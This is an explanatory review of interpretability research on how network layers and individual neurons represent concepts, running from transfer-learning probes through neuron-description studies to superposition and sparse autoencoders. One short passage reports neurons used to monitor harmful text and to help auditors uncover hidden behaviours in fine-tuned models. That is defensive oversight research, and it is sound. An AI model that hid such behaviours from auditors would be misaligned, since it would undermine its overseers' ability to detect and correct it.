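In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found that image classifiers can have more reusable high-level features in earlier layers than in the last layer before the output. They fitted linear probes to every layer of several classifiers. In a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a probe at layer 7 already had at least 98% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers after this point the tunnel. Inside it, the activations for each class bunch together, until they vary in only about as many directions as there are classes.

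This bunching helps with the original task but hurts on others, because two pictures of dogs end up at almost the same point and a later task can no longer use the differences between them. When the experimenters fitted probes for ten new classes from CIFAR-100, the probes usually worked best on the last layer before the tunnel. The tunnel was shorter when the network had more classes to learn. In a 34-layer ResNet, it began around layer 20 for 10 classes and layer 29 for 100. This may help explain why the last layers transferred so well in 2014, since AlexNet had only eight layers and had to separate 500 classes.

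Language models show a similar pattern. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's activations as a summary of a text in 32 tasks, such as sorting texts by topic. On nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through. Skean and colleagues think the last layer becomes too specialised for the training objective, which in most of these models is predicting the next word. Predicting that the next word is "the" requires little information about the paragraph as a whole.

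Compression alone cannot explain how well features transfer, because what a layer discards matters more than how much it discards. In models that predict the next word, Skean and colleagues found that activations are most compressed in the middle layers, where the features are often best. They argue that these layers have discarded noise but kept the meaning. In the image classifiers, the late layers discarded distinctions that other tasks needed.

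The middle layers of language models may also come closest to representing concepts in the everyday sense. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a comparison of how multilingual models represent different languages, in which the correlation between languages increased until about three quarters of the way through the model and then declined. If the first and last layers deal with particular languages, the layers between them may represent what a sentence means more independently of its wording.

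A vision model's best features can lie below the output even when it isn't trained on a fixed list of classes. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduced a model from Meta that learned to match images with their descriptions. Its features worked well for answering questions about documents, finding objects and estimating depth, but the best ones were in intermediate layers. A description rarely mentions how far away each object is, so this training may do little to preserve that information in the last layers. However, Odonnat and colleagues most often found the best features of vision models in the last layer.

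These results seem to disagree with those of 2014, when the first two layers transferred best and performance then declined, because the experiments measured different things. Yosinski and colleagues trained new layers on top of the copied ones. The new layers could compute whatever other features the task needed, so freezing a layer of edge detectors did not hurt performance. A linear probe adds no such layers. It does badly on edge detectors and improves as the network computes more complex features, then gets worse if the network discards information that the new task needs. The early layers are general because they keep information that many tasks can use, and the middle layers are useful because they have already computed many of the features a new task needs. Both kinds of experiment find that layers near the output can become too specialised.

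### How far transfer is evidence of concepts

Gains from fine-tuning are poor evidence that a network has learned concepts, since random weights of the right size and pretraining on fractals both produce them. Good performance with frozen upper layers is better evidence, because it shows that those layers preserve distinctions that matter for classes they never trained on. As with the 2014 results, though, those distinctions need not be ones people make.

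A stricter test changes how things look while keeping the categories the same. Neyshabur and colleagues used photographs, clip art and line drawings of the same 345 categories, such as birds and cellos, many of which are also in ImageNet. Pretraining raised final accuracy much less on drawings than on photographs or clip art, and the gain on drawings stopped growing after about 10 passes of pretraining. This suggests that much of what transferred was tied to the look of photographs, since a concept of a cello that did not depend on photographic detail should have helped a good deal with drawings of cellos. The result is not conclusive, because the networks also had 50,000 drawings to learn from and may not have needed much help.

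Poor transfer is not good evidence that a network lacks concepts either. A network may compute a feature in its middle layers, use it to choose an answer and then discard it, as the probes inside the tunnel suggest. A test that used only the last layer would miss the feature.

Transfer scores also do not show whether a network already had a concept or learned it quickly. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) compares images generated to activate individual neurons in a network trained on ImageNet, before and after further training on celebrity portraits. In the middle layers, some detectors for parts of the face had developed directly from ImageNet detectors. In the higher layers, most of the face detectors appeared to be new, although several had formed after only 100 to 600 portraits.

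## The view that single neurons stand for concepts

Transfer experiments measure how useful a layer is as a whole, so they cannot show what its individual neurons respond to. Some researchers therefore study neurons one at a time. They hold that neurons are natural units for understanding a network, and that most neurons have one main function that a person can describe. They accept that several neurons may respond to the same concept and that some neurons may be exceptions, but they deny that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures.

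One reason to expect single neurons to stand for concepts is that each has its own nonlinear step, which lets a network switch one neuron's signal on or off without changing its neighbours'. Like the grandmother cell, this view comes from neuroscience. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023) traces it to Cajal's "single neuron doctrine" and to a 1972 paper by Barlow, which applied the doctrine to perception.

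### Early detectors for faces and objects

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a nine-layer network on 10 million unlabeled images from YouTube videos. They then tested each neuron as a face detector on 37,000 other images. The best neuron classified 81.7% correctly, while always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%.

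Picking the best of many neurons inflates the accuracy, but the best neuron in the same network with random weights reached only 67.0%. When the researchers removed the faces from the training images, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%. So training on faces produced a neuron that was fairly selective for them. Other neurons responded to cat faces and human bodies.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) reported a similar result in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They trained a network to recognise kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets, without giving it labels for objects. For each neuron, they collected the image regions that activated it most and asked online workers to name what the regions had in common and mark any that did not fit. Many neurons in the later layers responded to objects. A bed is good evidence of a bedroom, so learning to detect beds helps a network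 recognise bedrooms.

Both studies depended on searching for a chosen concept or on people's impressions of a few images. Neither gave a standard way to score every neuron in a network.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied convolutional networks. A neuron in these networks outputs a map of activations across the image rather than a single number (Bau Lab, *Neuron Interpretation*). The researchers compared these maps with outlines that people had drawn around things in photographs.

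The method has four steps:

1. Assemble a set of labelled images. Bau and colleagues combined several existing collections into one of about 63,000 images and 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels apply to particular pixels, though a scene or texture label covers a whole image.
2. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position. Set a threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
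3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels where it exceeds the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels people labelled for each concept, and give the neuron the label with the highest overlap.

If *M(x)* is the set of pixels the neuron marks in image *x*, and *L(x)* is the set that people labelled with the concept, the score is:

overlap = Σ |*M(x)* ∩ *L(x)*| ÷ Σ |*M(x)* ∪ *L(x)*|

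The top of the fraction counts pixels in both sets, the bottom counts pixels in at least one, and both sums run over the images. Suppose dogs cover 10,000 pixels in some photographs, and a neuron marks 4,000 pixels, 2,500 of them on dogs. Together the two sets cover 10,000 + 4,000 − 2,500 = 11,500 pixels, so the score is 2,500/11,500, or about 0.22. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04.

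This is a lenient standard. If a concept covers 0.5% of the pixels and the neuron marks the same share, the neuron can reach 0.04 with only about 8% of its marked pixels on the concept. That is about 15 times the share expected by chance, so the association is real, but the other 92% of the marked pixels could be on anything. The score can also be too low for neurons that detect common things. A neuron that marks 0.5% of all pixels can't cover much of the sky, so its score for sky will be low even if it never fires on anything else.

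To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images for each neuron of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, highlighting the regions that activated the neuron most. People judged whether a given phrase described most of these regions. The table shows how many neurons had an interpretation that people agreed on, and the share of those neurons whose automatic label also fitted. The last column is the product of the two shares.

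| Convolutional layer | Neurons with an agreed interpretation | Automatic label fitted, among these | Automatic label fitted, among all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% | 35% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% | 54% |

The automatic labels were worst in the first layers, probably because the image collection had few labels for things like edges at a particular angle. In layer 5, where detectors for objects and their parts were most common, the method gave just over half of all neurons a label that people accepted. For a quarter of the layer's neurons, people did not agree on any interpretation. These figures support the view for many neurons in AlexNet, but they are far from showing that it holds for most neurons in every layer.

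### Whether random directions look as meaningful

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated a single neuron, and did the same for randomly chosen directions in the same layer. The images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for neurons. The researchers concluded that meaning lay in the activation space as a whole and that individual neurons had no special role.

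Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activation space. In the toy network with two neurons, a 45-degree rotation would replace A and B with two new directions, proportional to their sum and their difference. The opposite rotation restores the original activations, so no information is lost and a linear probe would do equally well before and after. If neurons were no more meaningful than other directions, the rotated directions should match as many concepts as the neurons do.

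The experimenters applied random rotations to the 256 neurons of layer 5 in AlexNet and scored the resulting directions as they had scored the neurons. The number of different concepts with at least one detector fell by about 80%. With partial rotations, it fell gradually as the rotation increased. Training had evidently aligned many concepts with individual neurons, although the network could have stored the same information in other directions.

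Szegedy and colleagues looked at only the few images with the highest activation along each direction. Images that are close together in activation space usually look alike, so the top few for almost any direction will seem to share a theme. Bau and colleagues tested selectivity better because they counted every position in 63,000 images where a neuron's activation exceeded the threshold, including positions where it responded to something unexpected.

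The number of neurons that match concepts also depends on how a network is trained. Bau and colleagues found far fewer matches in a network that used batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training. They suggested that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its representation as it learns.

The rotation test also compares neurons only with random directions, and other directions might be better. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with the principal components of its activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. The experimenters arranged images along each direction and showed people the sequence next to a shuffled copy. In every layer tested, people were on average better at picking the unshuffled sequence when it came from a principal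 component than when it came from a neuron. The important components also accounted for more of the network's behavior than the important neurons did. But picking out a smooth sequence is easier than naming a concept, so this study does not show that principal components match human categories more closely.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Olah and colleagues described the most famous evidence against meaningful neurons, a polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and car fronts. Nick Cammarata, who worked on that study, now thinks they were wrong. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the evidence that had convinced much of the field, including him, that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

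He now thinks the neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, reports that fox faces, rising flames and jets of water also activate it, while soft, rounded shapes tend to suppress it.

The older study relied partly on synthetic images, which a program adjusts step by step until they activate a neuron as strongly as possible. 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！* that these images could mislead because ImageNet has so many pictures of cats and dogs that the program tended to add whiskers and fur, even for neurons that detect something else. Cammarata's new images stay closer to the activations that real photographs produce. He also examined what suppresses the neuron, not just what excites it.

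The flames and jets of water are better evidence for the new reading than the cats and cars. People can find a common quality in almost any two things after the fact, but the "cat or car" reading doesn't predict that the neuron would respond to flames or that round objects would suppress it. A more demanding test would use simple drawings of V shapes with no animals or vehicles, and measure how much of the neuron's activity the shape explains.

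If Cammarata is right, the neuron is selective for a shape people can name, rather than a kind of object. The image classifier can use the shape as evidence for several classes at once. Other neurons in InceptionV1 already had simple geometric interpretations. *Curve Detectors* concludes that the network's curve neurons are not polysemantic, and that their weaker responses to edges and angles follow from how they detect curves.

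Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first led him and Olah to propose superposition in this network. A signal for cars seemed to spread across several dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He says his team traced the connections, ablated parts of the circuit, and found that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. That information is useful for recognising both dogs and cars.

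It was the only circuit of this kind that Cammarata had seen, and he knows of no other published example. If the new reading is correct, it removes one of the original reasons for believing in superposition. But later evidence came from other networks and methods, so the theory does not depend on this circuit.

### Recursive generalisation

Many neurons still respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron's responses spread to neighbouring cases, then to neighbours of those cases. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

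The idea risks explaining too much, since a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. But it does predict that, during training, each new response will appear next to one the neuron already has, whereas arbitrary packing would add responses in no particular order. Cammarata followed neurons through training and reports that this held everywhere he looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1.

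A neuron that grew this way may still not match a human concept. "Diy" and "do it yourself" mean the same thing, but no ordinary category includes both and every other word containing "iy". Recursive generalisation would explain why the responses belong together without showing that they form a concept people have.

Cammarata also argues that InceptionV1, on which researchers based much of the early case against the view that single neurons stand for concepts, was unusually messy. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained it with its original design, the late layers were messy again. When he added newer architectural features without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable.

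The result for the last layer is less surprising than it sounds, because the last layers of a classifier tend to group pictures by class, and people chose the classes. A neuron near the output that responds to one kind of car is picking out a distinction very like those in the training labels. The claim that the whole network is broadly legible is more important, because the middle layers have no labels of their own.

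Comparing the different sizes tests what happens when a network has too few neurons. The superposition hypothesis suggests that it will store unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Cammarata found that small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

He took this to an extreme by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. DeepTech深科技 reports that the remaining neurons responded to broad patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings, rather than to random mixtures. According to 高, one of them responded to curves at angles that ten separate detectors had covered before.

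This result is stronger evidence against the idea that any shortage of neurons produces arbitrary mixtures than against superposition in general. Mixing concepts does little harm if they rarely occur together, because the network can usually distinguish them. Curves occur in almost every photograph, so an early layer that detects them is one of the less likely places to find unrelated concepts sharing neurons. Such sharing is more likely in a language model, which has to store many facts that rarely come up together.

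### How many neurons in a language model have one job

Early attempts to describe neurons in language models went badly. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

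Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4% of them. He reports similar results for much larger models.

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current models have two sides because each one multiplies two quantities:

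activation = SiLU(*g·x*) × (*u·x*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers arriving from the residual stream, *g* and *u* are lists of learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth function that keeps large positive values and brings large negative ones close to zero. The first factor acts as a gate: when it is large, the second factor can make the activation strongly positive or negative. Counting the poles separately makes sense because they have opposite effects on later layers. It also makes a high score easier to reach, since a neuron with one function on its positive side and an unrelated one on its negative side would count as two clean poles.

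The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with him, and a *Titanic* neuron that responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The tool sometimes made a neuron seem to have unrelated functions. It analyzed only the preceding text, but the *Titanic* neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure is only a rough guide.

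The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much cleaner neurons have turned out to be, because the models, the tools and the standard of success all changed. In 2023 an explanation had to predict the size of a neuron's activations, including the weak ones. The new estimate mainly concerns whether a person or an AI agent would judge the neuron's stronger activations to have one main subject.

Predictions about new text are more informative than such judgements. In one test, an AI agent wrote a description of a neuron, and a second agent used it to write new examples without access to the neuron's weights or activations. DeepTech深科技 reports a trial on 200 randomly chosen neurons. Among the descriptions that could be scored, 76% of the new examples activated the neuron strongly, compared with 11% of examples that were close in meaning but should not have activated it. The descriptions had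 therefore partly captured where the neurons' categories end, but about a quarter of the examples that should have activated the neuron strongly did not.

### Whether a short description predicts a neuron

In November, Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues, including Cammarata, made the argument more formal in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many small blocks called experts and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. They tested three ways in which neurons could be bad units of analysis.

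The experimenters tested whether neurons rarely matter individually, with only clusters or directions playing identifiable roles. At each token, they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations among the chosen experts' neurons. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This helps the case for neurons because the weak activations are the hardest to describe. If removing them barely affects the model's predictions, a description can leave them out and still cover most of what the neuron does.

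A neuron's strong activations might still have nothing in common. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later ones used it, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron's main mode was about Colorado, and a rare second mode was about tornadoes. Some neurons, however, were genuinely polysemantic.

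They also ran baselines with random directions in this part of the study, which matter for the same reason as Bau's rotations. Finding few modes in neurons is evidence that neurons are special only if random directions have more modes or less coherent ones.

Grouping by connections can put two texts with little in common in the same mode because the network processes them in the same way. Tigges and colleagues mainly study computational function and treat similarity of meaning as secondary. This is a reasonable way to study a network, but a neuron with one function does not necessarily stand for one human concept.

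The last possibility was that no description would be precise enough to predict when a neuron fires. An AI agent wrote descriptions, and a second model used them in three tasks:

- **Detection.** The model judged whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random passages.
- **Simulation.** The experimenters ablated a neuron and then substituted activations that the model had predicted, token by token, from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
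- **Writing.** The model wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random passages make the detection task fairly easy, since few of them mention Colorado. The description "western American states" might score almost as well as "Colorado". Simulation is a better test because the predicted activations have to work inside the model. The 73% figure suggests that descriptions capture most of what strongly active neurons contribute, and that about a quarter of the recoverable effect depends on details the descriptions miss.

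### Judging neurons by what they add to the output

A neuron that fires on several unrelated inputs may still have the same effect each time, because an MLP neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore judged neurons by what they add as well as by what makes them fire. They translated the added vectors into words with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

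One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it helps the model produce "John". The neuron looks clearly polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description based only on what activates it does not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, and that what a neuron adds has roughly the same meaning in most layers. Individual facts were spread across many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact could be interpretable even though it was distributed.

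The John neuron also shows how much the result depends on what counts as a concept. A piece of software and an evangelist share a name but no category that people ordinarily use, so the neuron represents a word more than a person or thing. The 1% figure also concerns what a neuron adds on a given occasion, and the neuron's positive and negative activations could still have different meanings.

If neurons correspond to concepts, they should be useful for monitoring and controlling a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons from their descriptions and outputs, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with the neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained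 methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

The steering result is evidence that the network uses these neurons' signals, which matching the neurons to inputs cannot show. The detection result suggests that a few neurons do not fully capture a concept such as harmful text, since a classifier trained on labelled examples can usually capture more of it.

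### What the descriptions leave unexplained

Cammarata's essay drew strong praise and equally strong objections. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises several objections from *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, estimated that less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models is understood, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he thought it stretched the meaning of "readable" too far.

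Potts's objection was stronger in October than after Tigges and colleagues published their tests. Hilton's objection does not depend on whether the 90% estimate is right, because someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still have little idea how a million of them together produce an argument or a piece of code. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's measure different things, so both could be roughly correct. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

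Cammarata and his co-authors on the November paper work for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and has a commercial interest in models being understandable. Some supporting evidence comes from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap worked at Anthropic and studied a different model with a different method. Months before the essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a model's computations takes no more neurons than it does features from a sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns a large list of directions to use in place of neurons. However, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, 2024) reported human tests in vision that favoured learned features over neurons.

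The finding that a model can do without most of its weak activations came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (learned weights). It measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each token, with the loss allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models (those not divided into experts), the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

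| Family | Smallest to largest model | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of neurons needed grows much more slowly than model size, but it is already far more than a person could follow. Fully explaining one token in the largest Gemma 3 model might involve 286,000 neurons, even if each had a clear description. The comparison also slightly disadvantages large models because they start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute increase for them and leaves less room to remove neurons.

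The same study found that Goodfire's figure depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but they also left intact a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. When all the active neurons were ranked together, 12% were needed.

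The router may also make neurons in experts look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly one kind of token, the expert's neurons can end up firing on only a few different tokens even if they are not very selective themselves. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the same tokens as when the router did. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on what the token is. None of these results directly tests whether neurons have one main job, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check the 90% estimate.

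Descriptions of neurons that work well on ordinary text may also fail in unusual situations. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that researchers began this work partly to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour that nobody had seen yet. A neuron's description comes from the text on which researchers observed it. If the neuron has a rare second function, like the tornado mode of the Colorado neuron, a test on random passages will probably miss it, but an unusual prompt may trigger it.

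Even a perfect description of every neuron would cover only the MLP blocks. Language models also have attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and a residual stream. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need different tools for attention and the residual stream.

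## The view that concepts are directions shared across many neurons

In a language model's residual stream, which has no neurons, a concept such as Colorado probably lies along a direction that involves many coordinates. Some researchers think this is also true of most concepts in other layers. They think the natural units of a network are directions in activation space, and that a neuron is easy to interpret only when a concept's direction happens to line up with it. Hinton and Smolensky described similar distributed patterns in the 1980s, but the newer view adds a more exact claim about how the patterns combine.

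### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim is that a layer's activations are approximately a sum of fixed vectors, one for each concept, and that each vector is multiplied by how strongly its concept is present:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *zₘaₘ*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant, *aᵢ* is the vector for concept *i*, and *zᵢ* is the concept's strength in the input, which is zero when the concept is absent. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the sum might include vectors for tennis, for each player and for England. The network can take many nonlinear steps to compute the strength of the tennis concept, but the final step, from the strengths to the activations, has to be linear.

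The equation combines two ideas that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) separated. The first is that each concept has a single direction. The second is that concepts combine by addition and become more intense when scaled up. Chris Olah, who wrote that update, considers the second idea much deeper, because most methods would still work if a concept turned out to need several dimensions, but not if concepts turned out not to add.

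Early evidence came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models use for individual words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that one set of word vectors scored 75% on one analogy test and below 30% on a larger one. They distinguish a strong hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week that lie around a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since anyone can dismiss a failure as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the model, layer, feature and dataset behind each claim, and whether the feature can merely be read from the layer or the network also uses it.

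Whether a linear probe finds a feature can depend on how the experimenters define it. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white ones, but reached 99% when distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms the experimenters had not tried at first.

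### Superposition in a toy model

A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, which seems too few for every person, place and idea that a language model can discuss. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks fit in more features by using directions that are not quite at right angles. This causes interference, in which an active feature slightly changes the readings for the others.

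They tested whether training would produce such an arrangement in a very small network. Its input is a list *z* of feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability *S* and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a smaller number of activations and then recover it:

*h* = *Wz*

*z′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction. Multiplying by *Wᵀ* measures how far *h* points along each direction, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance *Iᵢ* of each feature and added up over all inputs:

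loss = Σ *Iᵢ*(*zᵢ* − *z′ᵢ*)²

Without the ReLU step, the network does best by storing only the most important features, one per dimension. With ReLU, it does the same if most features are active most of the time. But when features are rarely active, it stores more of them than it has dimensions.

When five equally important features share two dimensions and each is active 5% of the time, training arranges their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If each vector has length 1, the overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the others. The table shows the resulting readings when *b* is zero and the active features are at full strength.

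| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, its two neighbours get false readings of 0.31, and ReLU removes the negative interference with the other two. The total squared error is 2 × 0.309², or about 0.19. A network that used each of its two dimensions for one feature would represent those two without error but miss the other three completely. Its average error would be 0.6, about three times the pentagon's.

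Training reduces the interference further by making *b* slightly negative and the vectors slightly longer. In the pentagon, vectors of length 1.20 and a *b* of −0.447 would remove both false readings and still give exactly 1 for the active feature. But this makes weaker signals read too low, so a feature at half strength would read 0.28 instead of 0.5.

In the last row of the table, features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same activations as feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.618, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 2% of inputs, so the network can tolerate this ambiguity. If each were active half the time, the figure would be 81%. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

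Larger layers have much more room. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, calculated how much. They let the direction for reading a feature, *pᵢ*, differ from the direction that stores it, *aᵢ*:

reading for feature *i* = Σ *zⱼ*(*pᵢ·aⱼ*)

Each reading is accurate if *pᵢ* is nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of all the other features, even if the storage directions themselves overlap. Garg and colleagues proved that the number of neurons a layer needs to store *m* features, with at most *k* active at once, is roughly proportional to *k*² log *m*. Squaring the number of features only doubles the neurons needed, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples them. So a layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons, if few are active at a time. The proof shows that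 superposition is possible but doesn't show that training produces it. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear which properties of their toy models would carry over to real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network does store features in superposition, researchers have to find the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which learns to rebuild a network's activations from a long list of directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one with two layers:

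1. The encoder calculates the strength of each learned feature: *fᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ*·(*h* − *b*) + *cᵢ*), where *eᵢ* is a list of learned weights and *b* and *cᵢ* are learned constants.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activations from the strengths: *ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *dᵢ* is the direction of learned feature *i* and has length 1.
3. Training adjusts both layers to make |*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …) as small as possible.

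The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild the same activations in infinitely many ways, because it has more directions than the layer has dimensions. In the pentagon, the point in the last row of the table could be either feature 2 at 0.618 or features 1 and 3 at full strength. The penalty is 0.618λ for the first description and 2λ for the second, so training favors the first. This is usually correct if features are rare, but it is wrong whenever features 1 and 3 were present.

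Some methods search for sparse descriptions more thoroughly than an SAE does, but they are slower. Bricken and colleagues avoided them partly because these methods might recover information that the network could not access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so the next layer can probably recover whatever the encoder can.

The decoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a layer's activations as a weighted sum of directions, which is the form they would have under the linear representation hypothesis. It does this for any layer, whether or not the layer works that way, so researchers need other evidence that the directions mean something. One useful check is to measure how each learned feature affects the network's output, because SAE training doesn't use that output.

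### From Arabic script to the Golden Gate Bridge

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from that layer and focused on one SAE with 4,096 learned features.

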